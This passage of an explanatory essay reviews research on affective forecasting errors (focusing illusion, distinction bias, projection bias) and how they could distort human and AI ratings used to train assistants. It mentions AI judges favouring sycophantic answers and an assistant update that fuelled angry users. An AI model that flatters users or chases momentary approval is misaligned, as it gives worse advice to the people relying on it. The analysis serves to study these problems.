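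Students also expected Californians to be much happier with their cultural opportunities, but Californians were not. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that Los Angeles does offer more than Ann Arbor, but that residents often see the local attractions only when friends or relatives visit. When the researchers controlled for predicted satisfaction with either the climate or cultural opportunities, California's predicted advantage in overall satisfaction was no longer significant. It remained significant when they controlled for job prospects, finances or social life.

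When asked directly, the students rated climate as less important than job prospects, money, safety and social life. Its rating rose only from 3.06 to 3.28 out of 5 when they were judging a life in the other region. Schkade and Kahneman had also told half of the students that the survey was about climate and well-being, which did not change the importance ratings. So a passing mention of a feature may not be enough to produce the illusion. These students had to imagine a place that differed from their own, which brought the differences to mind.

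Nobody in the study moved. The students in California may have chosen to live there because they like sunshine, and someone who arrives from Michigan may keep noticing the sunshine for longer than someone who grew up with it. The students were also predicting another person's satisfaction rather than their own. A 1997 comparison by Loewenstein and Frederick, which Schkade and Kahneman cite, is closer to a personal forecast. One group predicted how various changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another judged how similar changes had affected theirs over the past decade. The first group expected future changes to matter much more than the second group thought past changes had.

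An assistant's answer about moving to another city resembles the Californian comparison. It will usually list the differences between the two cities, since the user already knows that she will still have to do laundry. This list is a reasonable answer to her question, but it doesn't describe her future week well, and she may rate the answer by imagining a life made up of the items on it.

### Income, mood and satisfaction with life

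In *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) tested the illusion on circumstances that people work hard to change. They asked working women what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, counting time when they felt a little low or irritable. The women also estimated the figure for people in various circumstances. Each row of the table gives the extra time in a bad mood, in percentage points, for the group named first.

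| Groups compared | Reported difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 or over $100,000 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| No health insurance or excellent benefits | 4.5 | 30.5 |
| Close supervision at work or none | 17.4 | 42.1 |
| Living alone or married, women over 40 | −1.7 | 13.2 |

The women exaggerated all four differences, and for the last one they also got the direction wrong, though the reported difference was tiny. They overestimated the differences for income and supervision by a factor of about two and a half, but the difference for benefits by a factor of nearly seven. So they expected income and benefits to matter about equally, when the reported difference was almost three times as large for income. This could lead someone to choose wrongly between a better salary and better benefits, which would not happen if she exaggerated both in proportion. However,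 the reported differences aren't purely effects of the circumstances, because women without insurance differ from women with excellent benefits in many other ways. The groups with the highest and lowest incomes were also small, with only about 60 members each.

Kahneman and colleagues then compared three measures of well-being in 745 women in Columbus, Ohio. Household income correlated at 0.32 with satisfaction with life as a whole and at 0.20 with the women's overall estimate of how much time they had spent in a good mood. For the third measure, the women rated how happy they had felt in each episode of the previous day, and the researchers averaged the ratings, weighting each by the length of the episode. This average correlated with income at only 0.06. Among 374 workers who had reported their feelings about every 25 minutes through a working day, the correlation was 0.01, and those with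 higher family incomes reported slightly more anger and tension as well as more excitement.

Unreliable measurement probably doesn't explain the weak correlation. When 229 women answered the same questions two weeks apart, their episode-by-episode happiness was about as stable as their life satisfaction. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the focusing illusion is part of the explanation, since people think of their income and standing when asked about life as a whole, but not when asked about breakfast. They add that people imagine spending extra money on leisure, but Americans with higher incomes spent more of their time working, shopping and looking after children, and less watching television.

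These figures come from American samples two decades old and are not a current estimate of how income and happiness are related. But they show that the same income can look fairly important or almost irrelevant, depending on whether a researcher asks for a judgment of the whole or adds up the parts. Anyone collecting hindsight ratings of career advice would have to make the same choice.

### Features that people seldom notice but should still weigh

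People can overweight a feature in a forecast even when it deserves considerable weight, so the focusing illusion doesn't imply that users should care less about salary, sunshine and insurance. Schkade and Kahneman add in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important.

Insurance is the clearest case. A healthy woman with good medical cover may not think about it for years, so it would hardly affect her answers to a survey about how she felt yesterday. She has it for the day she needs an operation. In the notation used earlier, that day is a separate outcome with its own probability $q$, and an average over ordinary days leaves out most of the insurance's value.

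Other features affect people even when they aren't thinking about them. A man who sleeps badly because of traffic may be short-tempered all morning without thinking of the road, so how often he thinks about it would be a poor measure of how much living there harms him. Schkade and Kahneman also concede that people do not get used to some things, such as being cold and wet, which is unpleasant even when everyone else is cold and wet too.

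In two studies of large changes, people benefited, but less than they had expected. According to Coleman, kidney patients in a 2008 study by Smith and colleagues predicted that a transplant would raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 a year later, and afterwards they reported an improvement of 15. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) compared home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years' time with their later reports. Moving into a purchased home was associated with higher satisfaction, but buyers overestimated the long-term gain. An assistant that had advised the transplant would have been right even though the patients overestimated its benefit. Whether it would have been right to advise buying the house depends on the price, since a buyer who expects too much happiness may be willing to pay too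 much.

Kahneman and colleagues treat income's higher correlation with life satisfaction than with momentary feelings as partly an illusion created by asking about life satisfaction. But later value can include more than feelings, so the higher correlation could equally reflect a considered judgment. A woman might seldom think about her income but value being able to support her parents or leave a bad employer. Their correlations are consistent with both explanations.

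So an assistant should not talk users out of a feature just because they will soon stop noticing it. To correct their forecast, it would need an estimate of how the feature affects people who live with it.

### Football fans and the rest of the week

If misplaced attention causes the error, people should forecast better after thinking about the rest of their lives. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) tested this on college football fans. In the first study, 88 fans predicted how happy they would be after a game between their two universities and on the days that followed. Before predicting, about half completed a diary of a day shortly after the game, which they believed was for an unrelated study. They estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as attending class and eating meals, and then planned the day hour by hour. These fans expected the result to affect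 their happiness less over the next three days than the other fans did, and they expected to think about the game less.

A second study asked 263 fans about their happiness on Mondays and Tuesdays during the season. Whether their team had won or lost on Saturday made no reliable difference. Some of the fans also listed what had been on their minds that day. Three of the 283 thoughts recorded in weeks after a game mentioned the game.

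The third study followed the same fans from forecast to outcome. Those who had not filled in the diary expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual on the day after a win, on a 9-point scale. Their team won, and they were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Those who had filled it in expected to be 0.08 points happier and were 0.54 points less happy. The error was thus 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. But the study included only 27 fans, and the direct test of whether the diary reduced the error was only marginally significant ($p = 0.10$), although a more focused test of the predicted pattern was significant. The first study, which had a larger sample, provides fairly strong evidence that the diary moderated forecasts, but it is much less certain how much the diary improved their accuracy.

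Wilson and colleagues next examined why the diary worked. Fans might have expected dull studying to cancel out the pleasure of a victory, or realized that studying would take their minds off the game. In a study of 73 students who imagined a fatal accident in space, a diary of neutral activities such as cooking made forecasts less extreme by about as much as one that mixed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities. Expecting to be occupied was enough to moderate the forecasts, even if the activities would not produce an opposite feeling.

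The fans had predicted their "general level of happiness", and Levine and colleagues later showed that many people misread this kind of question. The diary could therefore have worked partly by making it clearer that the question was about life as a whole. Wilson and colleagues considered a similar objection in 2000. They replied that voters had still overestimated the effect of the 1996 election when reminded of it before being asked about their happiness, and that students had overestimated the effect of a football victory when predicting how often they would be in a good mood. The diary also reduced how much people expected to think about the event, whereas the clarifying questions in the later exam study did not. Attention therefore seems to explain at least part of the diary's effect.

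An assistant could ask the user with the job offer to describe an ordinary Tuesday in the new city, from waking to bedtime, before she decides whether its advice appeals to her. This would take little time, and she would not have to wait a year to give a better rating. Nobody in these studies was evaluating advice, though, and the rest of a week distracts people from a football result much more easily than from a new job, which takes up most of that week.

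### Houses that differ in appearance

At Harvard, a lottery assigns first-year students to the house where they will live for the next three years. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) used the lottery to compare what students expected from the houses with how they felt once they lived there. The lottery removes a weakness of the California comparison, because students in an attractive house had not chosen it.

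According to The Harvard Crimson (2010), students told the researchers that their social life, the community and relationships with roommates would matter most for their happiness. Shortly before the assignment, however, their forecasts for particular houses depended much more on the buildings. They overestimated their happiness in the physically desirable houses and their misery in the others. Coleman describes this as an isolation effect. People who compare options concentrate on whatever varies, and the houses differed more in their physical features than in their social ones.

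To some extent this is sensible. If every house offers much the same social life, a student ranking the houses is right to look at the buildings instead. In the formula, a feature with the same $v_k$ in both options drops out of the comparison whatever its weight. The students' mistake was to expect the remaining differences to have a large effect on their lives. This mistake need not change how they rank the houses, but it would matter if a student could give up something else, such as a place with her friends, to get the better building.

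In a Korean study of dormitories (Shin, Kim and Suh, 2017), new students expected the facilities and a roommate with compatible habits to matter more for their satisfaction than whether the roommate was happy. Of these, only the roommate's happiness significantly predicted how satisfied residents were. Students already living in the dormitories ranked the features in the same mistaken way, so living there had evidently not taught them what their satisfaction depended on. If that holds more widely, a user may accurately report that she is content a year after a move and still credit the wrong part of the advice.

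### Comparing two options and living with one

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, explained more specifically how comparison affects a forecast. A person choosing between salaries of $60,000 and $70,000 sees both numbers, and the second is plainly better. Once she has taken a job, she lives with one salary and has only a vague sense of how good it is. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who consider an option alone can usually tell whether it is good or bad, relative to zero or some familiar standard, but not how good or how bad. When they see options side by side, every step up looks like an improvement. So comparison should exaggerate the difference between two good options or two bad ones, but not between a good option and a bad one, since people feel that difference even without a comparison.

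They first asked 249 students to imagine having written a book of poems and trying to sell it on campus. One group saw four sales figures together and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. Four other groups saw one figure each.

| Copies sold | All four seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

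Students who saw all the figures expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. Among students who each saw only one figure, the difference was 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Comparing the figures made students underestimate the difference between no sales and 80.

The effect disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book. Students know what a B is worth without seeing an A beside it. Hsee and Zhang consider grades an exception, but the result suggests that experience with a feature protects people from the bias. A user who has rented several flats may know better than a first-time renter what an extra room is worth to her.

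In their third study, students at a Chinese university made a real choice. They could recall a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. On a scale from −4 to +4, they rated the experience 0.09 on average, while those who chose the success rated it 2.61. Other students were given one combination without hearing of the alternative, and their average ratings were −0.71 for the failure and 2.41 for the success. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to students' enjoyment.

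Another group was told to choose whatever would make other students happiest, knowing that those students would never learn about the other option. Again about 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. A further 33 students only predicted which combination would make others happier, and 66% gave the same answer. The choice is therefore not explained by a taste for large chocolates or a belief that one ought to take the bigger reward. Paid annotators who compare answers meant for somebody else are in much the same position as these students.

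Replication results are mixed. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies with 824 online participants. The poem study replicated. The second study had compared forecasts with how people felt after reading lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words. In the new version, participants copied and pasted the words, and the results did not consistently show the bias. This is a problem for claims about experience, because the study that failed to replicate was the one with a real task, while everyone in the poem study, including those who saw one figure, only imagined their feelings. *Distinction Bias*, a page in FORRT's replication database, lists no other attempt, and so no independent replication of the chocolate study. Hsee and Zhang themselves found the same pattern with noises and pictures.

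### Two answers on one screen

Raters see two answers side by side, but the user will follow at most one. Suppose a user asks which of two flats to rent. One answer recommends the larger flat, an hour from her office, and the other the smaller one, within walking distance. The difference in floor area is a matter of degree, and it stands out in a direct comparison. If distinction bias works as Hsee and Zhang describe, raters will choose the larger flat too often. An assistant trained on their choices would learn to recommend larger flats with longer commutes.

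The focusing illusion could also affect how people compare answers. Nine tips look better than seven when both lists are visible, but a user who received only the seven would probably not feel that anything was missing.

This is an inference from studies of poems and chocolate. The closest tests on AI answers compare two kinds of rating and don't follow anyone who acted on the advice. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two methods disagreed about how the answers ranked in 58% of 500 comparisons. The suggested explanation is that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two answers together, as we would expect from distinction bias. But some of the disagreement must be ordinary inconsistency. When ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their choices between pairs of answers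 after three days, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

Experiments with AI judges fit the hypothesis better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), language models that compared two answers favoured the assertive, long-winded or sycophantic one, even though they were told to assess only whether the answers followed the user's instructions. They did this less when they scored each answer on its own. When two answers were equally good, the judges that compared them still picked a winner. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) likewise reports that pairwise comparison amplifies the biases of AI evaluators. These findings apply directly where developers use such judges in place of people, but they are only suggestive about human raters, who may be distracted by different things.

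Human raters don't always magnify small differences in the same direction. *Compare without Despair* (2024) found that their choices between two models became inconsistent when the models' answers were hard to tell apart. Random errors favour neither answer, so distinction bias would do lasting damage only where raters agree on which answer has more of something, such as length, options or square metres, and the extra makes little difference to the user.

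High agreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that comparison works well. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judging aesthetic quality agreed more closely when they compared items than when they scored them one at a time. Their correlations with the group's consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for single scores. Comparison may have helped them see real differences in quality, or it may have drawn everyone's attention to the same conspicuous feature. Either could raise agreement, so we can't tell from the correlations which happened.

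Asking raters what they care about would not settle this either if they resemble the Harvard students. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's stated priorities for AI answers can be only weakly related to features that researchers built into the answers. The relation can be stronger for qualities that people perceive in the answers, so some of the gap depends on what researchers measure and doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they care about.

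Hsee and Zhang recommend making predictions under conditions as close as possible to those of the later experience. For AI ratings, that would mean showing a rater one answer and asking how she would fare if she followed it. She would have no rival answer in view, but she might still compare the advice with her present life, much as a buyer who has viewed only one house compares its kitchen with her own. Single scores are also hard to compare across raters, because people use scales differently. In the aesthetic study, one annotator gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. A developer who switched from comparisons to single scores would have to correct for such habits before using the scores to rank anything.

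## Projection bias: judging the future from the present mood or need

Showing a rater one answer instead of two removes the comparison, but it doesn't change the mood she is in when she reads the answer. People often ask for advice because something has just upset or excited them, and they may rate the answer within minutes. A woman who quarrels with her flatmate and then asks an assistant whether to move out will probably still be angry when she presses thumbs-up.

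Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argued in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003) that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. A hungry shopper knows she will be less hungry after dinner but still buys too much. When a person is upset, projection bias resembles the impact bias, because she expects the upset to matter for longer than it will. When she is calm, she can make the opposite error and underestimate how much a future pain or craving will affect what she wants.

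### The model

Loewenstein and colleagues write $u(c,s)$ for the utility a person gets from $c$ when she is in state $s$. Here $c$ is whatever she will be experiencing, such as eating a snack, owning a coat or living alone. The state $s$ is anything that alters how much she likes it, such as hunger, anger or how used to it she is. If her present state is $s'$, she predicts that in the future state $s$ her utility from $c$ will be

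$$\tilde{u}(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s').$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects her future tastes to be identical to her present ones.

We can put invented numbers on the quarrel. Count staying in the flat as 0. Moving out is worth 6 to the woman while she is angry, but −3 once she is calm, because the rent is low and the flatmate is usually good company. She will live with the result when she is calm, so the true value is −3. With $\alpha = 0.4$ she predicts

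$$0.6 \times (-3) + 0.4 \times 6 = 0.6,$$

and she approves of an answer that tells her to give notice. She has not assumed that she will stay angry for ever. She gives her calm self more than half of the weight and still gets the sign wrong. If she had waited until moving out seemed worth only 3, she would have predicted −0.6 and rejected the same answer.

The formula simplifies the psychology by using one $\alpha$ for every state. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that a person who has just eaten might predict well what she will want when hungry, while a hungry person predicts badly what she will want when full. They also assume that people don't notice the error while making it, though they may know about it in general. The advice to count to ten before replying suggests that many people do know about it.

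### Snacks, mugs and a heroin substitute

The clearest evidence comes from a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues use as their main illustration. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. The options included healthy snacks, such as apples and bananas, and unhealthy ones, such as crisps and chocolate bars, though the researchers did not label them that way. Some workers chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others chose just after lunch. The snack would arrive at one of those two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

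| State when choosing | Will be hungry when eating | Will be full when eating |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Workers adjusted for how hungry they would be next week, but not by enough. Suppose the 78% and 26% reflect what people want when they are as hungry while choosing as they will be while eating. Hungry workers choosing for an afternoon when they would be full should then have dropped to 26%, but they dropped only to 42%. If we roughly treat the percentages as utilities, $\alpha$ was 0.31 for that group and 0.42 for full workers choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry.

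A study of coffee mugs by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gives similar values. People who own a mug usually ask more for it than others will pay, and here the average selling price was $6.37 and the average buying price $1.85. The researchers then paid each side for guessing the other's price accurately. Sellers guessed $3.93 and buyers guessed $4.39, both between the guesser's own price and the actual price. The same arithmetic gives an $\alpha$ of 0.46 for sellers and 0.44 for buyers. But these were guesses about other people, and people may know their own future tastes better.

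Stronger states also produce the error. People addicted to heroin came to a clinic for a maintenance dose of a substitute drug and chose between extra cash and an extra dose at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before receiving that day's dose valued the extra one almost twice as highly as those who chose just after.

Experience doesn't seem to eliminate projection bias. Office workers show it even though they have been hungry thousands of times. In another experiment like the one with mugs, buyers' agents made offers over five rounds and learned from feedback to bid more. When the researchers substituted a different object of similar value, the agents again started by bidding too little.

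### Coats, insurance and cars

These experiments involved small stakes or unusual people. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the same error among customers who ordered cold-weather items from a catalogue. Customers who project the day's cold onto the months ahead should order some coats on cold days that they later return. A temperature 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95%. If that is a relative increase, it would turn a return rate of 10% into about 10.4%, which is a small effect. But these were real purchases, and the weather on the day of the order should have had almost no bearing on whether customers kept them.

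Health insurance is a closer parallel to a rating. Chang, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Something in the Air*, found that insurers sold 7.2% more contracts on days when air pollution was one standard deviation higher. Customers could cancel free of charge during a cooling-off period, and they were 4.0% more likely to cancel if the air in that period was one standard deviation cleaner than on the day of the order. Those who cancelled had approved of the purchase in one state and changed their minds in another, and few can have learned in the meantime whether they would need the cover.

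Car buyers respond to the weather too. Busse and colleagues published a study of this in 2015, and an earlier version also covered houses. According to *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, people were more likely to buy a convertible when it was warm or sunny and a four-wheel drive after a snowstorm. They paid more for a house with a swimming pool in hot weather than in cold. A buyer keeps a car for years and a house for longer, so the weather on the day of the decision should hardly matter. Sales figures don't show whether buyers later regretted their choices, so the catalogue and insurance studies are more informative about regret.

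### Tiredness and plans for work

How tired users are matters for AI assistants because users often ask for plans. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, gives the example of Anna, a student with an exam the next day. Every hour of study is worth 3 to her, and the discomfort of studying at any moment equals the number of hours she has already done, so she should stop after three hours. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a fresh Anna feels no discomfort and expects only half of what is coming, so she plans six hours. After two hours she plans four in total, and after three she stops.

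Anna ends up studying for exactly the right amount of time because she is free to stop. Her mistake would harm her only if she had committed herself to six hours or put off another task, expecting to do it later. But if she had asked an assistant for a timetable at breakfast, she would have rated one with six hours of study above one with three.

Freedom to stop helps less when the reward comes only on completion. Kaufmann gives the example of a college application that takes six hours and is worth 12 units to the student but will cause her 18 units of discomfort. At the start she expects only 9, so she begins. As she works, the discomfort she expects from the remaining work never exceeds 12, so she finishes, with a net loss of 6. If the application were worth 11, she would give up after about fifty minutes and gain nothing. So an assistant that talks up the reward could leave her worse off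 by keeping her at a task she would otherwise have dropped.

Experiments on tedious work show errors in the same direction. In Batmanov's (2021) master's thesis, *Why Don't You Try Harder*, 115 online participants counted items in matrices. After three of these tasks, they predicted how many more they would be willing to do for £5 at the end of the session, knowing their answers could affect their pay. After twelve further tasks, they made the actual choice, which was on average 2.65 tasks lower than their prediction.

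In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch asked one group of people how much more of a tedious task they would be willing to do, some while fresh and others while tired. A second group, who had also worked on the task, predicted the answers of both the fresh and the tired workers. The predictors projected their own current tastes onto the workers, even when the workers were plainly in a different state. A paid annotator at the end of a long shift may likewise judge an exercise plan too demanding for a user who asked for it after a good night's sleep.

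### Impatience, new information and salience

Each of these results has other possible explanations, and the studies differ in which ones they rule out. People might be impatient, wanting something pleasant now and caring less about later. They might respond to the weather because it tells them something new about the climate. Or the current conditions might be salient, meaning they attract attention and so get too much weight, as in the focusing illusion.

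| Finding | Impatience | New information | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks for next week | Excluded: both snacks arrive at the same time | Unlikely: office workers know afternoon hunger well | Possible |
| Catalogue returns | Weakened by the wait for delivery | Unlikely: one cold day is poor evidence about a winter | Possible, but not as a mere reminder |
| Insurance cancellations | Unlikely: the benefit comes later | Possible | Possible |
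| Convertibles | Possible: the buyer can drive it that afternoon | Possible: a test drive in the sun is instructive | Possible |
| Own willingness to work | Possible: the prediction concerns later, the choice concerns now | Possible: twelve more tasks teach people how dull they are | Possible |
| Others' willingness to work | Excluded: somebody else does the work | Possible: a tired predictor also knows the task better | Possible |

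Impatience is the easiest of the three to set aside. The clinic patients chose between cash and a dose that would both come in five days, so impatience gave them no reason to prefer either. The swimming pool evidence also counts a little against impatience, since a house purchase usually takes too long for the buyer to swim on the day she agrees to the price. The evidence from gym membership is harder to interpret. In a study by Della Vigna and Malmendier, members on a monthly contract ended up paying $17 a visit and those on a yearly one $15, although they could have paid $10 each time. Members may have projected the enthusiasm of the day they joined, but Della Vigna and Malmendier suggested that people signed up to commit themselves to exercise and then lacked the self-control to go.

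New information is a serious alternative explanation for the insurance result. CUHK Business School's *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance* describes research in which media coverage of pollution best explained when households bought cover for critical illnesses. *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, by Chen, Yuan and Zhang, used the gradual introduction of real-time pollution reports in China and found that once the figures were public, higher pollution made people significantly more likely to buy private health insurance. If publishing the figures changes how people respond to pollution, they cannot be responding only to how the air makes them feel. The snack study doesn't have this problem, because the workers learned nothing about snacks from the time of day.

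No design in the table completely rules out salience, because a cold day makes it less comfortable to have no coat and also brings winter to mind. The returns do rule out the version in which cold weather merely reminds people to buy a coat they need, since orders would then rise but regret would not. The cold could still lead people to give warmth too much weight. In *Something in the Air*, Chang and colleagues compared several mechanisms and found the most support for projection bias and salience, without eliminating either.

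The best attempt to separate these explanations concerns illness. In one study, healthy people expected life on dialysis to rate 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect health, while patients rated it 0.56. If healthy people were paying too much attention to the disease, reminding them of everything else in a patient's life should raise their estimates. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried several such reminders in 2003, and the estimates fell. Asking people to think about how they would adapt could bring their estimates closer to the patients'. So too much attention to the disease doesn't explain the gap, though this may not apply to passing moods, since adapting to dialysis takes much longer than calming down after a quarrel.

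If salience is the cause, an assistant might only need to ask an angry user to describe an ordinary week. But if she is projecting her anger, she may picture the week accurately and still judge it as an angry person would, so she would do better to wait.

### What the model predicts about ratings

Let "hot" stand for the state in which a user asks and "calm" for the one in which she lives with the result. If the exchange itself is equally pleasant to her in both, the model implies that her rating of the same answer will differ between them by

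$$\alpha\,[\,u(c,\text{hot}) - u(c,\text{calm})\,].$$

For the woman with the flatmate this is 0.4 × 9, or 3.6 points, and her rating falls from 0.6 to −3 once she has calmed down, although nothing else has changed. She may rate an answer that told her to sleep on it higher by the morning. If she had also asked for help with a spreadsheet, her rating of that answer should stay about the same, because anger doesn't change what a working spreadsheet is worth to her.

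That last prediction would help to distinguish projection bias from a general effect of mood, which could affect the ratings of all answers alike. A test could ask users about their mood when they seek advice, then have them rate the same answer immediately and again the next day, before acting on it. It would need a comparison group who asked while calm, because ratings change over a few days anyway. It would also have to exclude users whose circumstances changed overnight, such as those whose flatmate had apologized. The studies of snacks, coats, insurance and tedious work did not test this with an AI assistant. Training on approval from angry users could be one reason why the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew fuelled users' anger, but OpenAI did not isolate the effect of users' moods.

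If users asked for advice at random moments, many of these errors would cancel out, because a user would sometimes be unusually fond of her flatmate and at other times unusually annoyed. But she is more likely to ask about moving out when she is annoyed. Other users do the same, so a reward model's training data would contain an error that most of them share.

Actions that people cannot undo make this worse. Loewenstein and colleagues show why with a durable good that lasts $D$ days, costs $P$, and has an average daily value of $\bar{\mu}$. On a day when its value to the buyer is $\mu_1$, she expects a total gain of

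$$D\bar{\mu} + \alpha D(\mu_1 - \bar{\mu}) - P.$$

Suppose an exercise bike would be worth 1 point a day to a buyer for 100 days and costs the equivalent of 120 points, so buying it would lose her 20. On an enthusiastic day, when she values it at 2, with $\alpha = 0.4$, she expects to gain 20. On a listless day, when she values it at 0, she expects to lose 60. With a single chance to buy, people with projection bias are as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. With many chances they tend to buy too much, because a person who doesn't buy today can still buy tomorrow, but a purchase is hard to reverse. A user can likewise consult an AI assistant at any hour. If she asks on five evenings whether to resign and is furious on only one of them, she may decide to resign that evening.

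Despair is the most dangerous such state because depressed people find it hard to imagine ever feeling better. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care whose will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, changed by an average of 30% within twelve hours. If a user approves of an answer that confirms her hopelessness, her approval is therefore very poor evidence that the answer was good for her. It is less clear whether depressed people project more strongly than others. In Batmanov's experiment, participants with more depressive symptoms had a slightly smaller gap between prediction and choice, but the gap arose because participants grew tired, not because they recovered.

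A user's mood or need usually passes long before it is clear how an assistant's advice turned out. Many American laws let consumers cancel certain purchases within a few days, and a company could likewise ask the user for a second rating the next morning. This would do little about the other forecasting errors, since a calm person can still overestimate how long a disappointment will last.

A rating's value depends on how close the rater's state is to the one in which she will live with the result, so the calm rating is not always the better one. In a 1988 study, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of cancer patients. A healthy user who asks for help writing instructions for her future care will rate the draft by preferences she may not have when it applies. A smoker who has just had a cigarette and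 asks for a plan to quit may likewise approve one that makes no provision for cravings. Even a rating that a user gives while living with the result can be wrong if she blames the plan for how bad she feels, an error known as attribution bias.

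## When a forecasting error changes which answer wins

The third premise of the argument for hindsight is that forecasting errors change which of two answers people prefer. This can happen only if a user misjudges the two answers differently.

Leave aside factual mistakes and the pleasantness of the exchange, and write the immediate rating of answer A as

$$R_A = V_A + b_A + \epsilon_A.$$

Here $V_A$ is the answer's later value, $b_A$ is the forecasting error that raters share, and $\epsilon_A$ is noise that varies from one rater to the next. The difference between two answers is then

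$$R_A - R_B = (V_A - V_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (\epsilon_A - \epsilon_B).$$

If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are equal, which is a level error, they cancel, however large they are. If A is the better answer, a ranking error puts B first, noise aside, when $b_B - b_A$ is larger than $V_A - V_B$. Frey and Stutzer (2013) similarly argue in *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility* that the standard economic model of choice still works if people mispredict their enjoyment of all goods to the same extent, but fails if they mispredict some goods more than others.

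### Staying or moving

Suppose that, for the woman with the job offer, staying would be worth 6.0 and moving would be worth 5.8, on a scale where 5 is neutral. The table shows how different errors would affect a comparison between the answers "stay" and "move". The last column applies the training formula given earlier, with $\beta = 0.25$ and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often.

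| Error | "Stay" | "Move" | Chance that a rater prefers "stay" | How often the trained assistant says "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 1.0 added to both | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Both distances from 5 doubled | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Both doubled, and 1.0 added to "move" for its sunshine | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.35 | 8% |

Adding a point to both answers changes nothing. Doubling both values adds 1.0 to one answer and 0.8 to the other, so it isn't quite a level error, but it can't reverse their order. It makes raters prefer the right answer more strongly than the later values justify, so training pushes the assistant harder toward that answer. The extra point for sunshine produces a ranking error, and the trained assistant tells 92% of such users to move.

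Doubling had widened the gap between the answers to 0.4, so the sunshine had to add more than 0.4 to reverse their order. Without the doubling, more than 0.2 would have been enough. Ranking errors are therefore most likely when the answers are close in value, which limits the harm to any one user. She can't lose more than the difference between the two errors, and in this example she loses only 0.2. But the assistant gives the worse answer to almost everyone who asks.

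A level error cancels out fully only if the same person rates both answers, and a user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen just one. If each user gets one of the answers at random, optimistic and pessimistic users will be spread evenly between them, and their outlook will add only noise. But if excited users phrase their questions in a way that leads to more adventurous answers, their excitement could make the reward model score those answers too highly.

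### Benefits that fade at different speeds

Impact bias includes errors about duration, and these can change which answer wins even when a user makes the same mistake about both. Suppose one answer recommends a new television, which will lift her mood by 3 points for 4 weeks. Another recommends spending the money on an evening class, which will lift it by 0.5 points for 40 weeks. Multiplying strength by duration gives 12 for the television and 20 for the class. If she expects both benefits to last twice as long as they will, the totals become 24 and 40, and the class still wins. If she expects both to last four weeks longer than they will, the totals become 24 and 22, and the television wins, because each extra week adds 3 to its total and only 0.5 to the class's.

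People sometimes mispredict which of two feelings will last longer. In *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad*, participants predicted that they would dislike someone who had hurt them a lot for longer than someone who had hurt them a little, but the opposite happened. They also wrongly predicted that they would dislike someone who had hurt them badly for longer than someone who had hurt another person badly. The proposed explanation is that intense feelings trigger the mental processes that reduce them, while milder feelings may not.

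These experiments come closer to showing a ranking error than most in this field, because participants predicted the reverse of the actual order. But the experiments were about resentment, and participants did not choose between the two injuries. If the result extends to advice, a user deciding whether to confront her flatmate will fear one bad argument more than a year of small irritations, and so will be too ready to approve of advice to put up with the irritations.

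Frey and Stutzer apply similar reasoning to a job that pays $30,000 more but is farther from home. They argue that people soon get used to money and status but not to losing time with friends and family, and that people underestimate this difference when they decide. In German survey data that followed the same people over several years, the effect of higher earnings on life satisfaction faded substantially, while the effect of a longer commute did not and, if anything, grew slightly. Higher pay or cheaper housing also did not fully make up for the lower satisfaction of people with long commutes.

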